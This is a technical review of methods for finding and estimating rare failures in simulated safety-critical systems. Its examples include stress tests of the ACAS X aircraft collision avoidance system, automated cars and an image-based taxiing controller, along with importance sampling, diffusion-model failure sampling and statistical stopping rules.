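Large airliners carry a system that watches nearby traffic and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot how to change the aircraft's vertical speed. Such an instruction, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", is called a resolution advisory. The systems on different aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send two aircraft the same way. The existing system is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace it, and gave Lee and colleagues prototypes to test.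 The developers of ACAS X computed its logic by optimisation over a probabilistic model of encounters, not by training a neural network, so the study tests AST on a complicated automatic system but not on a learned controller.

The simulator placed two aircraft equipped with ACAS X in starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic, which was fitted to a large body of radar data. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled the only disturbances, which were the changes of speed, climb and turn that pilots would make without an advisory. During an advisory, pilots followed its vertical instruction, and the search controlled only speed and turn. Each run lasted up to 50 steps of one second, and the search made 2,000 runs per encounter.

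AST found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 encounters. This is not a collision rate, because the starting positions favoured dangerous encounters and AST searched for ways to make them worse. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no near collision was possible from that start or the search had missed one. When they ran both methods on a laptop for the same computing time, random sampling found no near collisions at any time limit, while AST found more as the limit rose.

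Lee and colleagues sorted the 18 cases by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. In one, aircraft 1 was told to climb while above the other aircraft, sank below it before the pilot reacted, and then climbed back towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's next delay used up the remaining time. Other cases involved fast turns. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's movement from its distance, bearing and altitude, and a fast turn sharply shortens the time available. Most cases had more than one cause. In the example above, the aircraft were also turning towards each other.

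Two other groups depended heavily on the disturbance model. In one, the pilot first flew against the advisory, for instance descending after an instruction to climb, and complied only after a delay. The simulator allowed this because it sampled the pilot's intentions during the delay as if no advisory had sounded. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and most of the ones it didn't resolve required a very aggressive opposing manoeuvre. In the other group, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes in level flight when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. Real pilots receive a traffic alert before the first advisory, which the simulator left out, so Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted. Earlier intervention by ACAS X would prevent some of them but cause more alerts in ordinary traffic, and AST does not determine whether that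 trade-off is worthwhile.

Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft flew towards a common point, and found 25 near collisions. The most useful finding was a problem with the coordination messages, which pass between pairs of aircraft. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others go around it. In some runs all three received conflicting messages, so they all followed the same vertical rate and none gained any separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, and the developers of both systems were working on it. The search found it without any prior information about it, which is evidence that it can find real weaknesses. Fast turns never appeared as a cause with three aircraft, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how the test positioned the aircraft at the start.

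### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A new system can be safer overall than the one it replaces and still fail where the old one would not. To look for such cases, Lee and colleagues used differential adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The reward adds the bonus if ACAS X fails and subtracts the same bonus if TCAS fails. It also subtracts the miss distance of a safe ACAS X run, adds that of a safe TCAS run, and adds the log-likelihoods of both runs. The same tree search can maximise this reward. Once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can lead to different disturbances in the two simulators, so a difference in outcome may not come from the logic alone.

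Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters with a later prototype and kept the ten best runs for each. Of the 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X and none with TCAS, and these came from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, they found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting positions. They found this reassuring because it agreed with other studies in which ACAS X had the lower risk, but it is weak evidence by itself. Runs from the same starting position resemble each other, so it is better to compare the 10 starting positions with the 22. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, chance would produce a gap that wide about once in 20 tries. The number of failures a search finds also doesn't measure how often they occur in flight.

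The individual cases were more informative. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS failures often involved reversed advisories. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each instruction took effect only after the situation had changed. TCAS also tracks the other aircraft's altitude with a simpler filter than ACAS X does, which may have delayed its first advisory.

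The table lists the encounters that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, with the probability density of each.

| Test | What happened | Time of near collision | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | Crossing in altitude before the pilot responds | 36 s | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| ACAS X, two aircraft | One turns fast, the other descends fast | 48 s | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | All receive conflicting messages | 38 s | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
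| ACAS X, three aircraft | One is caught between two others | 39 s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Only ACAS X fails | Both approach at high vertical speed | 40 s | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Only ACAS X fails | One turns while climbing steeply | 45 s | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only ACAS X fails | Both turn towards each other in level flight | 40 s | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Only TCAS fails | TCAS reverses an instruction to cross | 41 s | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
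| Only TCAS fails | Two horizontal crossings | 50 s | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Only TCAS fails | Three crossings in altitude | 40 s | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Only TCAS fails | Both descend, one chasing the other | 43 s | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The figure 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is a probability density, not a probability, so its value depends on the units. Suppose it covered a single vertical speed, in feet per second, for each of 36 seconds. Switching to metres per second would multiply the density by 3.28 for each second, bringing the total to about 20, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and colleagues therefore call the number an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

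Changing the units multiplies the densities of all runs of the same length by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The factor differs between a 50-second run and a 36-second one, so the order of runs with different lengths can change. The table is also a reason for caution about the model itself, because by far the highest density belongs to an aircraft that turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second (4,800 feet per minute), which Lee and colleagues describe as operationally very rare.

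They reported their results to the ACAS X team and write that these contributed to the certification case. RTCA, the body that sets US standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. The coordination problem is the only failure that the article describes the developers working to fix. For most of the others, the contribution was that experts watched a replay of the case and judged it too rare to justify more alerts.

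### Other ways to choose the disturbances

Tree search over seeds needs many runs and produces no general rule for choosing disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts as the adversary. They tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car used a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for following the vehicle ahead. The modified model treated a pedestrian in the road as a vehicle and ignored anyone still on the pavement. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them.

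They report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search needed. However, their count for tree search is the average over 100 runs multiplied by 100, which they say represents the number needed for confidence in the result. The table gives the average without multiplying it by 100.

| Scenario | Tree search, published count | Tree search, average per run | Deep reinforcement learning |
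|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491,000,000 | 4,910,000 | 800,000 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1,850,000 | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610,000,000 | 16,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the 4 m scenario, even the published count doesn't support the claim, since 800,000 is 43 per cent of 1,850,000. The average tree search in that scenario found a collision in far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning used. However, deep reinforcement learning found collisions with better rewards in all three scenarios.

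The failure with the highest reward is not always the most likely one, because the reward uses −log(1 + M) instead of the log-likelihood, where M is a disturbance's distance from its average in standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2, so three disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 20 times as likely as a single disturbance of three. But the reward penalises the three small disturbances more, by 2.08 in total compared with 1.39 for the large one. A search with this reward therefore favours one large disturbance over several small ones, even if the small ones are more likely under the disturbance model.

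Koren and colleagues defined failure as any collision, but two of the three collisions were useless for improving the car because the pedestrian was at fault. In the first scenario, the pedestrian turned and walked towards the car. Only the collision with the pedestrian who started 4 m away and kept a nearly straight course exposed a fault in the driving rule, which does not react until a person is in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal model of blame.

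### Searches that find nothing

These searches rely heavily on the miss distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) examines what happens without it. A mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances, but the reward at each step favours likely ones. Until the adversary has found a failure, the reward may therefore lead it away from failures.

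One study simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and removed the reward term that depended on the distance between the car and the pedestrian. In a 50-step scenario, tree search found collisions and deep reinforcement learning found none. When the time step was halved, which doubled the scenario to 100 steps, tree search found none either. Only Go-Explore, which was developed for video games with rare rewards, still found collisions. It keeps a pool of points reached in earlier runs, picks one, replays the disturbances that led there and explores from that point.

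The other two methods found no failure in the longer scenario, even though the system can crash.

In the shorter scenario, Go-Explore found collisions that were less likely than those tree search found, so Koren and Kochenderfer added a second stage, the backward algorithm. It takes a run that fails and trains a neural network adversary to finish the run from a point near its end. It then moves the starting point back step by step until the adversary controls the whole run. The adversary may depart from the original run wherever that brings a higher reward. This stage improved every failure they gave it, but it used batches ten times as large as those of the original searches, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

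The backward algorithm also makes AST practical on slow simulators. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find a failure in a simple, fast simulator and then use it as the starting run in a detailed, slow one. In their example with a realistic laser-scanner model, a direct search took 135,000 steps of the slow simulator to find a failure. The two-stage method took 100,000 steps in the fast simulator and 6,330 in the slow one. On DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by NVIDIA, their method found a collision in 4,060 steps, or 10 hours. At that pace, 135,000 steps would take nearly two weeks.

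Some failures from the fast simulator have no counterpart in the slow one. The algorithm abandons a run if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without producing a failure, which removes many of these spurious failures with little computation. It has no similar check for failures that exist only in the slow simulator, because they leave no starting run to work from. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that steering the search towards known failures could make others harder to find. They accept this because their aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, not to estimate the failure probability.

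### One failure, many times

AST narrows its search once it has found a failure. According to Lee and colleagues, it then works only on raising the likelihood of the failure. Moss and colleagues saw this narrowing when they tested a flight management system's trajectory predictor, the software that turns a list of waypoints into a flyable path. The search chose waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a run counted as a failure if the predictor's own figures for the length of a turn differed by more than a set threshold.

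In 5,000 runs, AST found 4,394 failures, while random testing found 5 and routes sampled from a navigation database found none. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues warn that some failures differ only slightly, so the count is a poor measure of how many faults the software has. Some failures that only AST found were more interesting. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its proper end.

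The reported likelihood figures are hard to interpret. Under the printed formula, the 13.1 for AST is a ratio of two logarithms, but the same column lists 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for another method, which makes sense only as a ratio of likelihoods.

A simple protection against this narrowing is to start from many different initial states, as in the aircraft study. The search must then find a new failure each time, although the starts must be varied enough to allow different ones. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer see a benefit in focusing on the most likely failure, since no other failure can be more likely. That is true only when failures are compared individually, and only if the search has found the global maximum. They acknowledge that it can get stuck at a local maximum.

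### Learned controllers

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They simulated a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane. Once a second, the network received an image from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and returned a rudder command. In 400 random runs from different starting positions, under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was always within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

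The disturbances here were changes to the 128 pixels, which are too many for AST to choose one by one. Julian and colleagues instead used Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks. Given a limit δ on the change to any pixel, Marabou finds the image change that moves the rudder command furthest in a chosen direction. AST then had to choose only δ and the direction at each second. A run failed if the aircraft went more than 10 metres from the centreline.

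With pixels ranging from 0 to 1, the search found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 0.027, but found one when the limit was 0.028. At 0.035, always pushing the rudder the same way did not take the aircraft off the taxiway, but AST found a sequence that did. It turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, and the swing carried it over the edge. Julian and colleagues call this failure novel and non-obvious. When they used random pixel changes of that size instead of Marabou's, for about the same computing time, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline.

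The researchers then noticed in the pictures that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where small changes shifted the rudder much more. To test whether the gap mattered, they replayed the adversary's policy from other points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in a gap. AST produced the failure, but the researchers had to form and test a hypothesis themselves to get an explanation that a designer could act on.

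The likelihoods are less convincing. The disturbance model assigns a density based only on the size of the pixel change, with small changes more likely than large ones, so it treats all patterns of the same size as equally likely. But Marabou picks the worst pattern of a given size, which dirt or glare would hardly ever produce.

The published totals also show the effect of units described above. The failure at 0.040 takes 11 steps and has a log-likelihood of −98.1, while the failure at 0.028 takes 26 steps and has −125.8, so the stronger disturbance looks more likely. These totals fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, with δ measured in standard deviations. Measuring δ in pixel brightness instead adds 4.6 per step, which changes the totals to −47.5 and −6.1 and reverses the order. Extending the shorter run to 26 steps with undisturbed steps makes the order independent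 of units, and the failure at 0.040 is then more likely. Testers who compare failures should give all runs the same length.

Sometimes no disturbance model is available. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated three-lane highway. Their adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lane left or right, speed up, brake or do nothing. This gave 390,625 possible combinations at every step, and the likelihood of each was hard to estimate because drivers react to each other. Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the likelihood with human judgements of danger. People labelled moments from recorded runs as dangerous or safe, a second neural network was trained to predict these labels, and the adversary earned reward for moments the network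 rated dangerous. When the network's rating was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

They measured the results with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses in traffic. In one scenario, the tested car broke these rules in a median of 32 per cent of the moments in a failing run, compared with 21 per cent for a search guided by distance alone. This helps with the problem of pedestrians who walk into cars, because the tested car misbehaves more in the crashes found. But the reward has no likelihood term, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure and does not penalise a crash that needs eight drivers to act together.

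## How probable are the failures, and what does finding none show?

Falsification and adaptive stress testing (AST) return individual failing runs, but a single run, even the worst or the most likely, is not enough to estimate the risk of failure. Suppose a walking robot falls in one run that has a probability of one in a million, and in 10,000 other runs that each have a probability of one in 100 million. AST looks for the most likely failure, which is the one-in-a-million run. The other runs together cause a fall once in 10,000 walks on average, and make up 99 per cent of all falls.

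To estimate a risk, a tester has to count every failing run in proportion to its probability. The distribution over failures, p*(x), does this:

p*(x) = p(x) / P if x makes the system fail, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by the failure probability P makes the densities of the failing runs integrate to 1. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that optimisers tend to converge on one extreme or likely failure. By contrast, samples from p*, the resulting distribution over failing runs, show the different ways a system fails and how common each one is.

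Such samples can look very different from the most likely failure. For the drone that fails if ten gusts leave it more than 0.7 m too high, the most likely failure was a series of smoothly growing gusts. A typical failing run has the same upward trend, but with a lot of ordinary random variation added. Its probability density is around 200 times lower than that of the most likely failure, but there are vastly more runs like it.

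A tester can sample from p* by running random tests and keeping the failures, but this is slow. With k failures, the standard error of the estimated failure probability is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. The drone fails about once in 83,000 runs, so 100 failures would take about 8.3 million runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), that produces more failures, and then corrects for having done so. The estimate from N runs is

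P̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

Each run x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p is the disturbance model and q is the distribution used to sample runs. If q makes a sequence of gusts 1,000 times more common than p does, each failure with that sequence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure probability is right on average as long as q can produce every failing run that p can.

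For the drone, a good choice is to keep the random variation of the gusts but centre them on the most likely failure, so that their averages rise from 0.034 m for the first gust to 0.255 m for the last. The final error then averages 0.7 m, and half the runs fail. Each run's weight is exp(8.92 − 25.5e), where e is its final error in metres. A run that ends at 0.70 m has a weight of 0.00013, and one that ends at 0.80 m has a weight of 0.00001. After 1,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is 1.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 7 per cent. Random testing would need about 17.5 million runs for the same precision. At one second per run, random testing would take about 200 days, compared with 17 minutes for this method.

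The ideal q is p* itself. Every run would then fail and have weight P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers cannot write p* down, because it depends on P and the set of failing runs, which are both unknown. Practical methods therefore approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as normal distributions, for the member closest to p*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For normal distributions, the new mean for each gust is the average of that gust over the failing runs, weighted by the importance sampling weights.

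At the start there may be no failing runs to average. The method therefore sets a temporary, easier failure limit that a fixed share of the runs exceeds. Corso and colleagues give a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent for this share. If the drone's tester uses 10 per cent and changes only the averages of the gusts, the search goes roughly as follows:

| Batch | Average final error in the batch | Limit that the method sets | Average for the next batch |
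|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.21 m | 0.29 m |
| 2 | 0.29 m | 0.50 m | 0.55 m |
| 3 | 0.55 m | 0.70 m (the real limit) | 0.74 m |

A fourth batch, centred on 0.74 m, then gives the estimate. Testers have used the method to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision avoidance systems and automated cars.

The family of distributions limits what the method can learn. If the drone failed equally often at 0.7 m too high and 0.7 m too low, the gusts in failing runs would average zero. If the method used a single normal distribution with a fixed spread, its mean would end at zero, where it started.

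### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no such family. It expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. The drone ends above 0.21 m in a tenth of its runs. Of those runs, a tenth end above 0.39 m, a tenth of those above 0.51 m, and a tenth of those above 0.62 m. Of the runs above 0.62 m, 12 per cent end above 0.7 m. Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.12, or 1.2 in 100,000 again, although none of the shares to be estimated is smaller than one in ten.

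The algorithm simulates a batch of runs from the disturbance model, keeps the 10% that come closest to failure, and copies them until the batch is full again. Identical copies would add no information, so it changes each one through a series of small random steps, keeping it no farther from failure than the farthest run it kept. Every step requires another simulation. If the steps are too small, the copies stay close to their parents and the estimate rests on far fewer independent runs than the batch contains.

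Opinions differ on how well splitting works for long disturbance sequences. Corso and colleagues say it scales to many dimensions better than the cross-entropy method, while Delecki and colleagues say that black-box methods of this type struggle with many dimensions.

### A precise estimate that misses most of the risk

Suppose the drone also fails if it ends more than 0.6 m too low. That happens in 14.7 of every 100,000 runs, which raises the failure probability to 15.9 in 100,000. A tester who has found only the upward failure again draws 1,000 runs from the shifted gusts. The estimate is still 1.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 7 per cent, but the true probability is 13 times as large.

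The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of runs too rare to see in practice. Under the shifted gusts, a run ends more than 0.6 m too low about twice in 10¹⁵ tries, and any such run would have a weight of at least 33 billion.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this is a general danger. They take a normal variable with failures in both tails and sample around only one of them. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error estimated from the sample stays small. Corso and colleagues advise testers to look for large weights as a sign of a bad sampling distribution, but that check fails here because no failing run in the sample has a weight above 0.00014. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can also underestimate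 the failure probability without the tester noticing. In splitting, for example, all the surviving runs at some level may belong to one family of failures, and small random steps will rarely move a copy across the safe region to another family.

A known remedy is to sample from a mixture of distributions, each centred on the most likely failure of one family. For the drone, half the sampled gusts could push up and half down. But the tester must know every family of failures, and with a black box they may not.

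Arief and colleagues propose a way round this. They train a neural network on a first batch of runs to classify disturbances as safe or failing, and set its boundary so that doubtful disturbances count as failing. Importance sampling on this enlarged set gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the network is poor, the bound is loose but still valid. The proof assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as large in every component does too. The drone satisfies this in each direction, because stronger upward gusts always push it higher. Learned controllers may not satisfy it, since a robot might recover from a hard shove that triggers a wide step but fall after a gentler one that doesn't.

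### Generating failures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, and it can represent distributions with many separate clusters. Training adds noise to real examples in small steps and teaches the network to undo each step. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model on disturbance sequences in their method, DiFS. The network also receives a robustness score as input, so a tester can ask for sequences that score 0.3, or for failures.

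DiFS first trains a network on runs from the disturbance model, then repeats the following steps until its score threshold reaches failure. It uses the network to generate sequences for requested scores between the current threshold and failure, simulates them, and records their actual scores. It then lowers the threshold to a level that 30 or 50 per cent of the new runs reach, and retrains the network on all the runs so far that meet the previous threshold.

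Delecki and colleagues tried it on five systems, including a simulated lunar lander and an automatic system that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. Both have conventional controllers, not learned ones. Noise in the lander's readings of its position and angle can make it miss its pad, and each run has 400 disturbance values. Noise in the F-16's readings of its orientation and rotation can make it hit the ground, and each run has 1,200 values. They gave each method 100,000 simulations and repeated everything with five random seeds.

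To check the results, they also ran ordinary random tests until they had 1,000 true failures. For the lander, this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, and gave a failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million. The standard error is 3 per cent, based on about 1,100 failures. With only 100,000 runs, random testing would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure.

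Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated failure nearer to them than their fifth-nearest true failure. The table gives the average and spread over the seeds.

| Method | Lander: generated runs that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: generated runs that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 0.667 ± 0.071 | 0.876 ± 0.043 | 0.687 ± 0.035 | 0.981 ± 0.005 |
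| Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 0 | none | 0.424 ± 0.411 | 0.341 ± 0.359 |
| AST | 0.912 ± 0.065 | 0.031 ± 0.016 | 0.410 ± 0.489 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |

AST makes the lander fail in 91 per cent of its runs but covers only 3 per cent of the failures, because it keeps repeating the one likely failure it is designed to find. The DiFS samples also help to explain the failures. They fall into two groups, in which a nearly constant error in the observed position and angle makes the lander drift to one side or the other.

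However, DiFS does not estimate the failure probability. Importance sampling needs the value of q(x) for every run, and a diffusion model produces samples without directly giving that value. Delecki and colleagues mention that it could be computed but report no failure probability estimated this way. Their reference figures are also worth checking. In the simplest test problem, a failure occurs when one standard normal number is above 3 in absolute value and a second, independent one is above 3. The probability of this is 3.6 in a million, but their table lists 3.5 in 100,000.

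Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to varying starting positions. Their simulated car follows a hand-written driving rule through a junction while another car approaches, and noise disturbs its view of that car. When the other car came from the same road, random testing found 1,028 collisions in 707.2 million runs, and the cross-entropy method found none. Of the diffusion model's runs, 21 per cent ended in a collision, and coverage was 0.80. When the other car came from the west, the diffusion model's collision rate was under 1 per cent and its coverage fell to 0.43, so more than half of the true failures had no generated failure near them.

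A tester with a new system would not have a figure like 0.43, because calculating it takes about 1,000 true failures. Collecting those for the western approach took 50 million random runs, which a sampler is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ten thousand runs without a failure

Random testing that finds no failure still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If each run fails with probability θ, N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − θ)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for θ gives almost exactly 3/N, so after 10,000 clean runs the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.0003. If the true probability were higher, 10,000 clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

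The drone would pass 10,000 random runs 89 per cent of the time. The bound of 0.0003 would then be true but 25 times higher than the actual failure probability. Corso and colleagues give a more general inequality for the same situation, but its 95 per cent bound for 10,000 runs without a failure is much weaker, at 0.014.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) set out the statistics of such testing for automated cars in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. Their formula for the chance of k failures in t runs gives the 3/N rule when k is zero. They also describe a Bayesian version, which combines the test results with a prior, a distribution representing the assessor's beliefs before testing. If the assessor considered all values of θ equally plausible, the average value of θ after 10,000 clean runs is about 0.0001. Because a full prior is hard to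 justify, conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial beliefs and uses the compatible prior that gives the most pessimistic result.

The 3/N rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the disturbance model and that the controller stays the same, so the count restarts after a software update. Showing that a failure rate is low also takes a great many runs. Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, though that figure fits deaths better than all crashes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is no higher takes about 200 million miles without such an accident.

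A directed search that finds nothing gives no such bound. Its runs are not drawn from the disturbance model, and each depends on the results of earlier ones, so thousands of them may explore the same small region where no failures occur. For the steam condenser in the falsification competition, 3/N would give a bound of 0.0002 after the 15,000 simulations in which five tools found no failure, but FReaK found one in every attempt. The benchmark also specifies only the range of the input, not how likely each value is, so the failure probability is undefined.

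A tester who wants both a thorough search and a bound on the failure probability can split the budget. If 5,000 runs go to a search and 5,000 to random testing, and neither finds a failure, the random tests support an upper bound of 0.0006.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Random testing can also estimate how likely the next run is to show something new. The method comes from statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If many kinds have appeared only once, other similarly rare kinds have probably not appeared yet.

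Suppose a walking robot falls in 60 of 10,000 random runs. An engineer sorts the falls into nine kinds, which occurred 38, 12, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Five kinds occurred once, so the chance that the next run shows a new kind of fall is about 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The estimated chance of any fall is 0.006.

The related Chao1 estimator gives the number of kinds still unseen by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 25/2, or about 12 more kinds. The figure is very rough because the counts are so small, but it shows that unseen kinds of failure can outnumber known ones even when the unseen kinds together account for only a small part of the risk.

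In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer (a program that generates random inputs) tested an image-processing library, and each path through the code counted as a species. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After a day, the estimate had dropped to about 8 in 10 million, and no input had crashed the library. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, since a crash would take a path not yet seen.

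This bound works only if the tester also classifies the runs that pass. If the robot's engineer classifies only the falls and there are none, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The engineer could instead classify every run by the order in which the feet land after a push. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer classifies the runs. If each of the 60 falls counts as its own kind, the estimate rises from 0.0005 to 0.006.

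*STADS* also requires that the way of choosing inputs stay the same during testing. The fuzzer in the example doesn't meet this requirement because it adapts to what it has found. Ten minutes into a run, the same statistical framework gave a forecast of 71.7 per cent for the share of the program's statements that the tests would have executed after fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 per cent, and Böhme attributes the jump to the adaptation. An AST search adapts far more strongly, so counting the one-off failures in its results doesn't give a valid estimate. Even with random testing, the estimate covers only the inputs that the tester's software can generate.

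### When to stop testing

Many testers stop when they have covered the space of disturbances. One measure of coverage is the average distance from each point on a grid over that space to the nearest test. Corso and colleagues also describe stopping when new tests hardly raise the coverage. But grids quickly become too large to be useful. Dividing each of the drone's ten gusts into ten bands gives ten billion cells. Zhao and colleagues also object that the divisions are arbitrary and that even complete coverage doesn't give a probability of failure.

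They argue that the decision to stop should depend on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and repair, and on how much of it the assessors will accept. They measure this risk as the probability of failure in a scenario picked at random according to how often each occurs in use. When tests are organised by type of scenario, such as "pedestrian crosses at a junction", the tester estimates this probability by multiplying the failure probability within each type by that type's share of driving and adding the results.

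Their model of repair assumes a single fault that causes a failure with probability q per random scenario. If any test triggers the fault, engineers fix it and the risk falls to zero; otherwise it stays at q. After t random tests, the expected remaining risk is q(1 − q)^t. With q = 0.0001 and 10,000 tests, that is 0.000037, so random testing removes 63 per cent of the risk on average.

Suppose the tester instead divides driving into 100 types of scenario and runs 100 tests in each, and the fault occurs in only one type. The outcome depends on how common that type is:

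| Share of driving | Chance that one test of that type triggers the fault | Expected remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | 0.000000003 |
| 20 per cent | 0.0005 | 0.000095 |

Testing by type is far better than random testing when the dangerous scenario is rare in traffic, because that scenario gets many more tests. When the scenario is common, testing by type removes only 5 per cent of the risk, because nearly all its tests go to other scenarios. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its formula and heading agree with the calculation.) Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

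Finding more faults may also do little for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds a hundred such faults reduces the risk less than a random test that finds one fault that causes a failure every five years.

The model assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new one, which is a strong assumption when engineers repair a controller by retraining it. Zhao and colleagues offer their models as a proof of concept. They do not give a finished stopping rule or settle what level of risk is acceptable for an automated car.

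### The simulator's failure probability

Every probability above depends on the simulator and its disturbance model. The drone's standard error of 7 per cent covers only sampling error. If the real gusts have a standard deviation of 0.12 m instead of 0.10 m, the failure probability is 18 times higher, and further runs under the old model would not reveal this. Wang and colleagues set their sensor noise "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". If the printed value uses the same units as the road, the noise has a standard deviation of about 65 lane widths. Their rate of 1.45 collisions per million runs therefore applies to the simulated car under that noise and doesn't predict collisions for any real sensor.

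Zhao and colleagues suggest directly comparing failure rates on the road and in the simulator. In their invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83 per cent. After the tester improves the simulator, near misses occur in 58 of 2,000 runs (2.9 per cent), which meets the 95 per cent requirement. Another 50,000 runs put the simulated rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent.

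That narrow range applies only to the simulator. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4.8 per cent. Two similar rates can also come from quite different failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. When failures are as rare as safety requires, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will match it perfectly.

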